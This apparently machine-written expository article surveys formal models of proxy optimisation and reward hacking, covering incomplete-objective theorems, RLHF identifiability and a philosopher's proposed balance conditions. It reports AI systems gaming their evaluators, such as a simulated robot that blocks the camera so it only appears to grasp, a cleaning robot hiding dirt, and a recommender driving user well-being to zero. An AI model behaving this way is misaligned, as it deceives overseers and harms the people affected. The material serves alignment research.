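# Formal models of proxy optimisation when evaluators observe only part of the outcome

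## Judging an outcome from part of it: setting and terms

Proxy optimisation means improving a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Schools do it with exam results, and hospitals with waiting times. It is almost unavoidable in artificial intelligence (AI), because most AI systems learn by raising or lowering some number, and a person has to choose that number or supply the judgements behind it. That person, the evaluator, usually cares about more than she can write down or see. Since the start of the 2020s, researchers have built small mathematical models of what happens to the other things she cares about when an AI system, the agent, optimises hard for the part she captured.

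An office manager who judges the night cleaner from the doorway is in a similar position. She can see that the floor shines, but not whether he broke a mug and binned the pieces, or whether last week's dust is under the rug. This hardly matters if the cleaner is conscientious, but it starts to matter when she bases his pay on what she sees from the doorway and he has many evenings to find out what pleases her. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional robot doing the cleaner's job. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. If its reward depends on how happy people seem when they see the office, it can earn as much by hiding a mess under the rug as by cleaning it up.

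### An incomplete objective and an incomplete view

The robot goes wrong for different reasons in the vase and rug examples. In the vase example, its objective is incomplete. Nothing in the robot's score depends on vases, so the score would stay the same even if the manager stood in the room and watched the vase fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They suppose that the evaluator cares about several aspects of the world but can give the agent an objective that covers only some of them. They prove under what conditions optimising such an objective must eventually leave her worse off.

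In the rug example, the manager's objective may be complete, but she sees only part of the outcome. She wants no dirt anywhere, including under rugs, and would mark the robot down if she looked there. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator like this, who compares runs of an agent by everything she cares about but sees only part of each run and has to guess the rest. The paper gives the example of chatbots that read web pages the user never sees, while the user still clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Even a full record does not always help, since few people have time to check everything a system did on a long task.

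OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early real case, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators judged it on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had the right standard, but they could not judge depth from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see, which stopped this particular behaviour.

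The two problems are worth separating because they need different repairs. A better camera won't protect a vase that the objective leaves out, nor will adding a term for hidden dirt help an evaluator who cannot see under the rug. The problems can overlap, though. Lang and colleagues note that an objective may omit something precisely because whoever wrote it had limited information.

Management writers and economists knew both problems long before AI researchers took them up. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, describes universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. It also describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims clerks by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained and overpaid customers kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned to pay when in doubt.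 The universities mostly left teaching out of the reward, while the insurer wanted accuracy but did not see overpayments. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from an observation about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Economists later modelled pay for jobs in which only some of the tasks are measurable.

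A third precursor is the economics of incomplete contracts. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete, but it omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that objectives for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts do. Nobody can think of every circumstance, covering more of them takes effort, and some things that matter cannot be put into an enforceable or learnable form. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This is a reason to ask how much damage a gap does instead of assuming that a careful designer will leave none.

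### States, attributes and proxies

Models of incomplete objectives need only a few terms, which can be illustrated with the three-room house in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Suppose that a robot cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and that each room has a cleanliness score.

A state describes the world at one moment in every respect the evaluator cares about, and each of these respects is called an attribute. For example, if the attributes are the cleanliness of a house's attic, bedroom and kitchen, the state (3, 2, 1) means that the attic scores 3, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 1. True utility, written U, gives each state a single number based on all its attributes, and it increases with each of them. If a point of cleanliness is worth 1 in the attic, 2 in the bedroom and 3 in the kitchen, then U(3, 2, 1) = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

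A resource constraint limits which states the agent can reach. If each point of cleanliness takes an hour and the robot has six hours, the three scores can add up to at most 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write the constraint as C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and C is a function that rises with every attribute. In the house, C is the sum of the scores minus 6. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the least value it can physically take. For a room, this might be 0, meaning that nobody has cleaned it. Other attributes can fall much further, as when savings turn into debt, and how low the bound is affects how much an agent can destroy.

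A proxy is the function that the agent optimises in place of true utility. Suppose the robot's proxy is the attic score alone. This is a subset proxy, because it depends on only some of the attributes. The other attributes, the bedroom and kitchen scores, are unmeasured. At (3, 2, 1), the proxy is 3 and true utility is 10. If the robot instead spends all six hours in the attic, the state becomes (6, 0, 0). The proxy doubles to 6, true utility falls to 6, and both unmeasured attributes are at their lower bound.

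A proxy can leave out part of the outcome without ever ranking a worse outcome strictly above a better one. In one version of an example from Skalse and colleagues, each room is either clean or not, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never produces such a reversal. A proxy that counts only the attic does, because it gives 1 to cleaning the attic and 0 to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true values are 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if a reversal exists anywhere among the available ways of behaving, so hackability means only that a reversal is possible. Whether an agent reaches one depends on how it searches, and the theorem on unmeasured attributes needs further assumptions to conclude that it will.

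### Trajectories, policies and returns

When an evaluator watches work unfold, scoring a single state is too crude. A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through in one run, such as dirty kitchen, mop in hand, clean kitchen. The reward is a number attached to each state, here perhaps 0, 0 and 3. The return, written G, is the trajectory's total reward by the evaluator's true standard, so this run has a return of 3. Many models reduce later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step. With a factor of 0.9, the 3 points, which come two steps after the start, count as 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43.

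A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "when the kitchen is dirty, fetch the mop". The same policy can produce different trajectories because chance also affects what happens. If the mop is missing one day in four, the kitchen stays dirty that day and the return is 0. On the other days the return is 3, so the policy's average return is 2.25 without discounting. The best policy is the one with the highest average return.

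All of this assumes a reward function, but for most interesting tasks nobody can write one down. People can recognise a good backflip or a helpful answer far more easily than they can give a formula for one.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a higher reward. When the reward function is missing, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses one that a computer infers from people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work for video games and simulated robots. The agent begins by acting roughly at random. The system cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows a person two of them side by side. She says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. A neural network, the reward model,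 learns to assign rewards so that the clips she preferred get higher totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy to earn more of this predicted reward. The new policy produces new clips, and the comparisons, reward learning and policy training keep running together.

This approach is attractive because it needs little human judgement. OpenAI reports that the simulated backflip took about 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

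Language models are trained in a similar way. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences between pieces of text and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. In current practice, this is one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where success can be verified without human preferences. Lambert describes the reward model fitted to preferences as at best a proxy for the real objective.

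To get from choices to rewards, the computer needs an assumption about how returns produce choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which says that the probability of the evaluator preferring trajectory a to trajectory b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(G(a) − G(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The larger the positive number β, the more reliably the evaluator picks the run with the higher return. If β = 1, run a has a return of 3 and run b has a return of 2, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so she picks run a about 73 times in 100. If the returns are 3 and 0, she picks run a about 95 times in 100, and if they are equal, she is equally likely to pick either. At β = 3, she picks the better run about 95 times in 100 even when the returns differ by only 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that the gap between two chess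 players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other in the same way.

People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent, however large the difference between the options.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

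If the evaluator sees everything and follows the Boltzmann rule, her choices are enough to find the best policy. This follows from results in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Given unlimited comparisons of trajectories, the choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant.

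Each value of σ comes from exactly one input, so differences in return can be calculated from the evaluator's choice probabilities. Suppose that β = 1, and that the evaluator prefers a to b 73.1 per cent of the time and b to c 88.1 per cent of the time. Then G(a) − G(b) is 1 and G(b) − G(c) is 2. The three returns could be 3, 2 and 0, or 13, 12 and 10, and no comparison can tell these apart. The best policy is the same either way, because adding 10 to every return adds 10 to the average return of every policy. The rewards at individual steps can remain unknown too, since 3 points at the end of a run and 1 point at each of three steps give the same total.

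The result depends on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who always picked the better run would reveal only the order of a, b and c. Her answers would fit returns of 3, 2 and 0, but also returns of 100, 2 and 0. A policy that always produces b gets 2 under both sets of returns. A policy that produces a or c with equal probability averages 1.5 under the first set and 50 under the second, so which policy is better depends on the set. Under the Boltzmann rule, the frequency of errors shows how far apart the returns of two runs are. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other patterns of error would not carry this information, and that people rarely behave exactly as a learning algorithm assumes. The frequency of errors can also only be estimated, because data sets are finite.

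So the guarantee is an idealisation even when the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann rule but call it an optimistic assumption, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive. They drop the assumption of full observation. An evaluator who sees only part of a run cannot respond to its true return, so her choices follow the return she expects given what she saw, and inverting the rule recovers that expected return instead of the true one.

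## A recommender scored on two of four attributes

In a 2014 online discussion, years before anyone proved a theorem about incomplete objectives, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in Neth, *Against Proxy Optimization*, 2026). If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result, as King Midas did when his food turned to gold.

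Russell writes "often" rather than "always", and his sentence doesn't specify whether the extreme values are high or low, or whether the outcome is worse than what came before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model settles these questions under explicit assumptions. Rohin Shah, who runs the Alignment Newsletter, welcomed the model as a formalisation of Russell's point, and the NeurIPS meta-reviewer valued it for "formalizing accepted lore". Later work has adapted the model, including *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026).

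### The assumptions

The model has L attributes. True utility U and the constraint function C both rise with every attribute. Both are also continuous, meaning they never jump when the state changes slightly.

The evaluator cannot change the world herself, so she has to give the agent a proxy, which can depend on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, but it need not otherwise resemble true utility.

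The agent then improves the proxy gradually. If f(t) is the speed at which each attribute is changing at time t, the state at time T is

s(T) = s(0) + ∫ f(t) dt, integrated from t = 0 to t = T.

Every state along the way must be feasible. In the long run, the proxy must get arbitrarily close to the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grow without limit if it has no upper bound. The model makes no other assumptions about the agent, which may take any route and use any algorithm, so conclusions about where it ends up apply to every agent that optimises thoroughly enough.

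The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that C rises with every attribute. All the attributes then compete for a single pool of resources, which the Alignment Newsletter suggests thinking of as money, and lowering any attribute frees resources that the agent can use to raise any other. The robot that knocks over a vase is an example, because going around the vase would take time that the robot could use to move the box. The agent would have no reason to change an attribute that took no resources to preserve, but the model rules such attributes out. A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper warned that a casual reader could miss how much the result depends on these assumptions.

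### Ranking content for users

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks videos, articles or posts. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The example represents limits on user attention and screen space by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore tell the system to maximise ad revenue plus engagement quality.

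Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0. The best feasible state then has 5 for every attribute, since 4 × 25 = 100, and its true utility is 20. An even split is best because the attributes are squared, so each one-point increase uses more of the 100 than the last. Raising an attribute from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit, while raising it from 5 to 6 uses 11.

The recommender's proxy measures only ad revenue and engagement quality, so it is highest when all resources go to those two, which brings each to √50, or about 7.07. Diversity and well-being are then 0, and true utility is about 14.14.

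Whether this is a loss depends on where the platform started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that it began with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being were high. For example, ad revenue and engagement quality might have been 1 each, and diversity and well-being 7 each. The system could then pass through these states:

| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
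|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy improves at every step, while true utility rises to a maximum and then falls below its starting value. In the last step, the system gives up a full point each of diversity and well-being to gain only 0.07 in each attribute it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar curve, on which true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. They find an eventual loss of true utility whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

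If the platform had started with attribute values of 1, 1, 5 and 5, its true utility would have been 12, and the same final state would have been an improvement. Measuring more attributes also helps. A system that maximises the sum of three attributes ends with 5.77 in each and a true utility of 17.32, while one that maximises ad revenue alone ends with 10.

### Why the unmeasured attributes hit bottom

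The zeros in the last row do not depend on the particular formulas for utility and the constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the following as their Theorem 1:

*If the proxy is continuous and rises with each of its J < L attributes, and the state converges to a final state z, then every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound in z.*

To see why, suppose the recommender settled at (7, 7, 1, 1). It could lower diversity from 1 to 0 without affecting its proxy. The squares would then add up to 99, leaving enough room to raise ad revenue from 7 to 7.07. This would raise the proxy from 14 to 14.07, so a system that gets ever closer to the highest possible proxy cannot settle at (7, 7, 1, 1).

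The general proof, as Neth sets it out, takes the same steps. Suppose some unmeasured attribute in z is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower this attribute slightly, keeping it above the bound. The proxy stays the same because it does not depend on this attribute. C falls strictly below 0 because it rises with every attribute.
2. Raise one of the measured attributes by a small amount. Because C is continuous, some increase is small enough to keep C at or below 0.
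3. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy than z. However, the agent's proxy approaches the highest feasible value, and because the proxy is continuous, z must have that value. This is a contradiction, so no unmeasured attribute can be above its bound.

The argument doesn't involve true utility, so it shows that the unmeasured attributes fall to their minimum but not that this is bad for the evaluator. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and point out that the final state may be optimal, since some things people care about deserve very few resources. The theorem also applies only if the state converges, which it won't do if the proxy can grow forever.

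### What a lower floor does

The recommender is an awkward example for studying harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case that meets the conditions of their main theorem, but it fits the model's assumptions only when every attribute is non-negative. The square of −3 is 9, the same as the square of 3, so lowering an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, and C no longer rises with every attribute. Even if community well-being could fall to −1,000, pushing it below 0 would free no resources for the other attributes. The recommender's best state would still be (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and true utility would still end at 14.14.

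An example with two attributes avoids this problem. Let true utility be

U = −e^(−s1) − e^(−s2),

and let the constraint be s1 + s2 ≤ 2. Each attribute behaves somewhat like sleep or food. More of it always helps, but the benefit shrinks towards nothing, while a shortage hurts more and more. At 3, an attribute contributes −0.05 to true utility, at 0 it contributes −1, and at −3 it contributes −20.09.

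Suppose the world starts at (0, 0), where U = −2. The best feasible state is (1, 1), where U is about −0.74. The evaluator can measure only s1, so she gives the agent s1 as its proxy. By Theorem 1, s2 falls to its lower bound b, and s1 rises to 2 − b. True utility at the end is therefore −e^(b−2) − e^(−b), which depends heavily on b:

| Lower bound of s2 | Final state | True utility at the end | Compared with the start |
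|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | −1.14 | better |
| −0.66 | (2.66, −0.66) | about −2 | about the same |
| −1 | (3, −1) | −2.77 | worse |
| −3 | (5, −3) | −20.09 | much worse |
| −5 | (7, −5) | −148.41 | far worse still |

The proxy and the starting state are the same in every row. With a lower bound of 0, the agent does some good by using two units of resources that the starting state left unused. With a lower bound of −3, it uses the same two units and then keeps trading s2 for s1, one for one, long after the exchange has stopped being worthwhile. An evaluator who watched only the proxy would see it rise to 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so she might well prefer the second, disastrous outcome.

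### When harm is guaranteed

Theorem 2, the paper's main result, describes when this pattern holds in general. In the theorem, optimisation is *u-costly*, for some number u, if true utility ends up at u or lower whenever the agent's proxy converges to its highest feasible value. If the proxy only gets near that value from time to time, true utility must at least keep returning to about u or lower.

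The theorem is that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its J < L attributes, and every unmeasured attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the lower bound of k is below B.

The theorem's B depends on the chosen utility level u, the proxy, the unmeasured attribute and the fixed lower bounds of all the other attributes. In the exponential example, true utility is certain to end below −10 if the lower bound of s2 is below about −2.30, and below −100 if the bound is below about −4.61. In any one world of this exponential kind, the fixed lower bound of s2 limits the damage. The evaluator becomes "arbitrarily worse off", as the paper's introduction puts it, only across a range of possible worlds with lower and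 lower bounds.

Neth restates the theorem with a low bound for *some* unmeasured attribute, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim the result for *any* of them. The original wording is stronger because any one unmeasured attribute that can fall far enough is sufficient.

### The compactness condition

In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded (it fits inside some finite box). The sets in Theorem 2 are closed because U and C are continuous, so compactness only requires that they be bounded. This means that every state far enough from the current one must be either infeasible or worse than u.

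The definition needs both conditions. The set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 is unbounded, because one can always lower an attribute further (the condition ignores the lower bounds). The set of states with U(s) ≥ u is also unbounded, because one can always raise an attribute further. The question is whether one can keep lowering some attributes to raise others, without limit, while U(s) stays at or above u.

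In the exponential example this is impossible. A state at least as good as the start has U ≥ −2, so neither exponential term can be below −2, and both attributes must be at least −0.69. Since the attributes add up to at most 2, neither can exceed 2.69, and all such states fit inside a small square.

Neth gives a case in which the condition fails. Suppose true utility is x + 2y and x + y can be at most 5. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the evaluator would always want to trade more x for y. True utility is 5 at (5, 0), 10 at (0, 5) and 20 at (−10, 15). If the proxy is y, the agent drives x to its lower bound, which is what the evaluator would have chosen.

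The three-room house also violates the condition, because an hour of cleaning always adds three times as much true utility in the kitchen as in the attic. Optimising the attic score did harm there, but a robot that optimises the kitchen score ends at (0, 0, 6) with a true utility of 18, the best state available. So when compactness fails, proxies can still do harm, but harm is no longer guaranteed for every proxy.

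### How the proof works

The exponential example shows why compactness leads to harm. Let u = −2, the utility of the starting state. Among feasible states at least as good as the start, the highest proxy is about 2.66, at (2.66, −0.66). If the lower bound of s2 is below −0.66, the agent can reach states with a higher proxy, such as (2.70, −0.70), but all of them are worse than the start. Because the agent's proxy must approach the highest feasible value, it eventually passes 2.66 and stays above it. From then on, the evaluator is worse off than at the start, whatever route the agent took.

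The same reasoning works in general. Let S be the set of feasible states with utility of at least u. If S is empty, every feasible state already has utility below u. Otherwise, the proxy has a maximum on S because S is compact; without compactness, the proxy might increase without limit. S is also bounded, so we can choose B below every value that the unmeasured attribute k takes in S. If the lower bound of k is below B, the agent can start from the state in S with the highest proxy, lower k, and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, as in the proof of Theorem 1. This gives a higher proxy than any state in S, so an agent that optimises the proxy thoroughly ends up with utility below u.

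The proof in the other direction assumes that compactness fails for some u and constructs a proxy that does no lasting harm. Under this assumption, some attribute goes to plus or minus infinity along a sequence of states that all have C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u. If an attribute goes to plus infinity, the proxy is that attribute alone. If an attribute goes to minus infinity, the proxy uses all the other attributes and is constructed to rise along the sequence.

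The agent then visits these states one after another. To get from one to the next without breaking the constraint, it passes through a state that has the lower of their two values for each attribute. This state satisfies the constraint because C rises with every attribute. Utility may fall along the way, but it keeps returning to at least u while the proxy grows without limit.

This argument leaves out the lower bounds. In Neth's example, y can only grow forever if x falls forever, and a finite lower bound on x prevents that. With two attributes, this gap in the argument is easy to close by setting the lower bound at each state in the sequence in turn. The agent's final state is then at least as good as u, however low the bound goes. With more attributes, several may have to fall together, and the published proof doesn't cover this case. The gap does not affect the half of the theorem that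 predicts harm.

### Falling sensitivity

Compactness is hard to judge by looking at a real problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore give conditions that imply it, using a quantity that they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the gain in true utility per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i).

The numerator is the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute, and the denominator is the extra resource that the increase uses up.

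Sensitivity, the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute, explains why true utility rises and then falls in the recommender example. Each point of any attribute adds 1 to true utility, and a small increase from level x takes 2x units of resource per point, so the sensitivity is 1/(2x). At the start, ad revenue is at 1 and has a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity is at 7 and has a sensitivity of about 0.07, so shifting resources from diversity to ad revenue raises true utility. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and no further shift can raise true utility. At (7, 7, 1, 1), diversity has a sensitivity of 0.5 and ad revenue about 0.07, but the system keeps shifting resources in the same direction because its proxy omits diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use sensitivity to choose which attributes a proxy should contain as circumstances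 change.

By their Proposition 1, the compactness condition holds if all of the following are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to 0.
- U and C are additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute each.
- The resource cost of a small increase in an attribute never falls below some fixed positive rate.

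The exponential example satisfies all three conditions. The sensitivity of each attribute is e^(−s_i), which shrinks towards 0 as s_i grows. Both functions are sums, and every unit of each attribute uses one unit of resource.

The proof follows a straight line away from the current state indefinitely. If no attribute falls, the constraint eventually stops the movement, so some attributes must fall to free resources for the others. The attributes that rise become less and less sensitive, until each further unit of resource put into them adds almost no utility. The attributes that fall remain at least as sensitive as they were at the start, so each unit of resource taken from them lowers utility by at least a fixed amount. Past some point, every unit moved produces a net loss. Because of the minimum resource cost, each unit by which an attribute falls frees at least a fixed quantity of resources,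 so the total amount moved keeps growing. The losses add up without limit, and utility eventually drops below any given u.

Diminishing returns are common, and the next hour of sleep or dollar of revenue plausibly matters less the more one already has. Separability is harder to accept. It requires that diverse content have the same value whether the community is thriving or miserable, and that producing it cost the same however engaged the users are. One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell called this "an incredibly strong assumption" and wanted it written out in formulas. However, the proposition gives only sufficient conditions, so the compactness condition can hold without separability. Neth has doubts about the compactness condition itself and proposes other conditions in its place.

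### Speed, uncertainty and other causes of change

The theorems concern the long run and do not predict how soon true utility starts to fall, or whether it rises first. In the exponential example with a lower bound of −3, an agent might use up the spare resources before it touches s2, so that true utility improves from −2 to −1.14 before it gets worse. Another agent might first drop s2 to −3, sending true utility to −21.09, and then raise s1. Both end at −20.09. Agents that take the same route can also differ in speed. If s1 rises by 1 a day, the evaluator is worse off than at the start by the third day, while at 0.01 a day this takes about nine months. As Neth notes, conclusions about speed would need further assumptions about the agent's path.

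The model has no uncertainty either. Each change the agent makes to the world has exactly the intended effect. Neth sketches a way to add chance by letting each number in the state stand for an attribute's expected value. The results still hold, but true utility can then depend only on those expected values. An evaluator could not, for example, care whether diversity and well-being tend to collapse at the same time.

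In the model, the agent causes everything that happens. On a real platform, users leave, competitors appear and moderators step in. These outside changes might keep an unmeasured attribute from reaching its lower bound, but they might also push it down faster, and Neth thinks it unwise to rely on them to help. They also make harm harder to trace. If community well-being falls during an election campaign, the designers may not be able to tell how much of the decline their ranking system caused.

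Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell objected that the model assumes an agent with general abilities, which can exchange any attribute for any other, whereas engineers build AI systems for specific tasks. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers and a single score could capture human preferences in general. The model can partly represent limited abilities. If an agent cannot lower an attribute beyond a certain level, that level is the attribute's minimum, even if physics would allow a lower one, so a more capable agent is one with lower minimums. In the exponential example, an agent that can push s2 no lower than −0.5 leaves the evaluator with a true utility of −1.73, which is better than her initial −2. With the same proxy but an agent that can push s2 down to −3, she ends up with −20.09.

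## Happiness, beauty and the conditions under which a proxy does harm

Theorem 1 implies that if an agent optimising a subset proxy converges to a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lower bound. Whether this harms the evaluator depends on how bad that state is for her. Theorem 2 addresses this with the compactness condition. Neth, a philosopher, argues that compactness does not explain when proxies do harm, and proposes two other conditions. His paper appeared as a preprint in June 2026 and is forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*.

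He uses "proxy failure" to mean that true utility eventually falls as the agent maximises the proxy. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which describes something weaker, a pressure in complex systems that pushes a proxy away from its goal. A proxy can drift from its goal and still lead to better outcomes than doing nothing.

### A world with two values

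Neth's main example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further point of an attribute doubles the resources it needs, so 3 points of happiness take 8 units and 4 points take 16. The best feasible state gives 10 units to each attribute, which puts both at about 3.32 points and true utility at 6.64.

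Suppose the evaluator can measure only happiness, so the proxy is x. The agent ends with beauty at 0, which still uses one unit because 2^0 = 1. The other 19 units go to happiness, so happiness and true utility are both about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), where true utility is 4.

An agent that starts at (3, 3) and wastes nothing might pass through these states:

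| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The agent first uses up spare resources, which helps. After that, it gives up beauty to increase happiness. Each further point of beauty it gives up adds less happiness, and the last adds only 0.08 points.

### Compactness is too weak and too strong

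The example satisfies the compactness condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so if their sum has to stay above some level, neither can fall very far. An evaluator who starts at (2, 2) still gains from the proxy. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it cannot fall below 0. With a lower bound of −1, the agent would end at (4.29, −1), where true utility is 3.29, and the same evaluator would lose.

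Compactness is too weak in the sense that it can hold in a world where the proxy does no harm. A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper made a similar point in 2020, summarising the theorem as roughly that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily poorly if an arbitrarily poor area of the space exists. The theorem does not establish whether the bounds in an evaluator's own world are low enough.

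Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If true utility is at least m in every state, then the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least m is the set of all states with C(s) ≤ 0, which is unbounded and so not compact.

Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with σ(x + y), where σ is the S-shaped function from the Boltzmann rule. Compactness now fails, but true utility, which always lies between 0 and 1, ranks the states as before. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and the agent still ends at (4.25, 0). If it starts from (3, 3), the proxy still does harm, as true utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986.

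A small repair to Theorem 2 handles this example: assume compactness only at the utility level u being considered, because the half of the proof that predicts harm uses it only there. For σ(x + y), compactness fails only at levels of 0 or below. It holds at the utility of (3, 3), so a low enough bound on beauty still guarantees a final state worse than (3, 3). The repaired result still depends on low bounds, and it cannot establish unlimited harm because a bounded utility function rules that out by definition.

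The dispute matters beyond this model because many decision theorists think that utility should be bounded. If an agent tosses a coin until it lands heads, and loses 2^n units of utility when this takes n tosses, its expected utility is minus infinity, because each possible n has probability 1/2^n and so contributes −1. Any plan with even a tiny chance of leading to this gamble would also have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility could not rank such plans. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) reports Arrow's 1970 theorem that any utility function that meets the conditions of expected utility theory must be bounded above and below. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) shows that if an idealised agent considers all computable environments and its utility is unbounded below in a computable way, its expected utility is either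 undefined or minus infinity.

These arguments are not decisive. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that other decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and rank such gambles without giving them numerical expected values. The proxy model also contains no gambles. But Neth's case against compactness doesn't need these arguments, because proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

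### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's replacement conditions concern what the unmeasured attributes contribute to a good state. The weaker one is about the best states available:

*Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, some unmeasured attribute is above its lower bound.*

Theorem 1 implies that all unmeasured attributes are at their lower bounds in the agent's final state. If Minimal Balance holds, that state cannot be optimal. In the example, beauty is 3.32 in the only optimal state, so Minimal Balance holds and the agent does not reach that state.

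He defends the condition by comparing attributes to people who bargain over a fixed pool of resources. He suggests that a good bargain would leave at least one attribute outside the proxy with something. The model does not guarantee this, though it is plausible for many values. Suppose that happiness is the unmeasured attribute, beauty counts double, and happiness takes eight times as many resources as before. True utility is then x + 2y, and the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state is (0, 3.58), with happiness at its lower bound, and an agent that maximises beauty ends up there too. Compactness holds here, so it does not imply Minimal Balance. The sigmoid example shows that Minimal Balance does not imply compactness either.

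Missing the optimum is a mild complaint, since almost everything people do misses it. Minimal Balance holds whether the world starts at (3, 3) or at (2, 2), so it cannot separate the harmful case from the helpful one. The stronger condition compares the final state with the status quo:

*Actual Balance: some unmeasured attribute k is above its lower bound in the starting state, and the starting state has higher true utility than every feasible state in which k is at its lower bound.*

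The agent's final state has k at its lower bound, so that state must be worse than the starting state. Because true utility is continuous, it must drop below its starting value at some point and stay below it. In the example, the best feasible state without beauty has a true utility of 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for every starting state with a true utility above 4.25, including (3, 3), and fails for (2, 2).

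Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance. A state that maximises true utility is at least as good as the starting state, and so better than every state with attribute k at its lower bound. Any state that maximises true utility must therefore have k above that bound.

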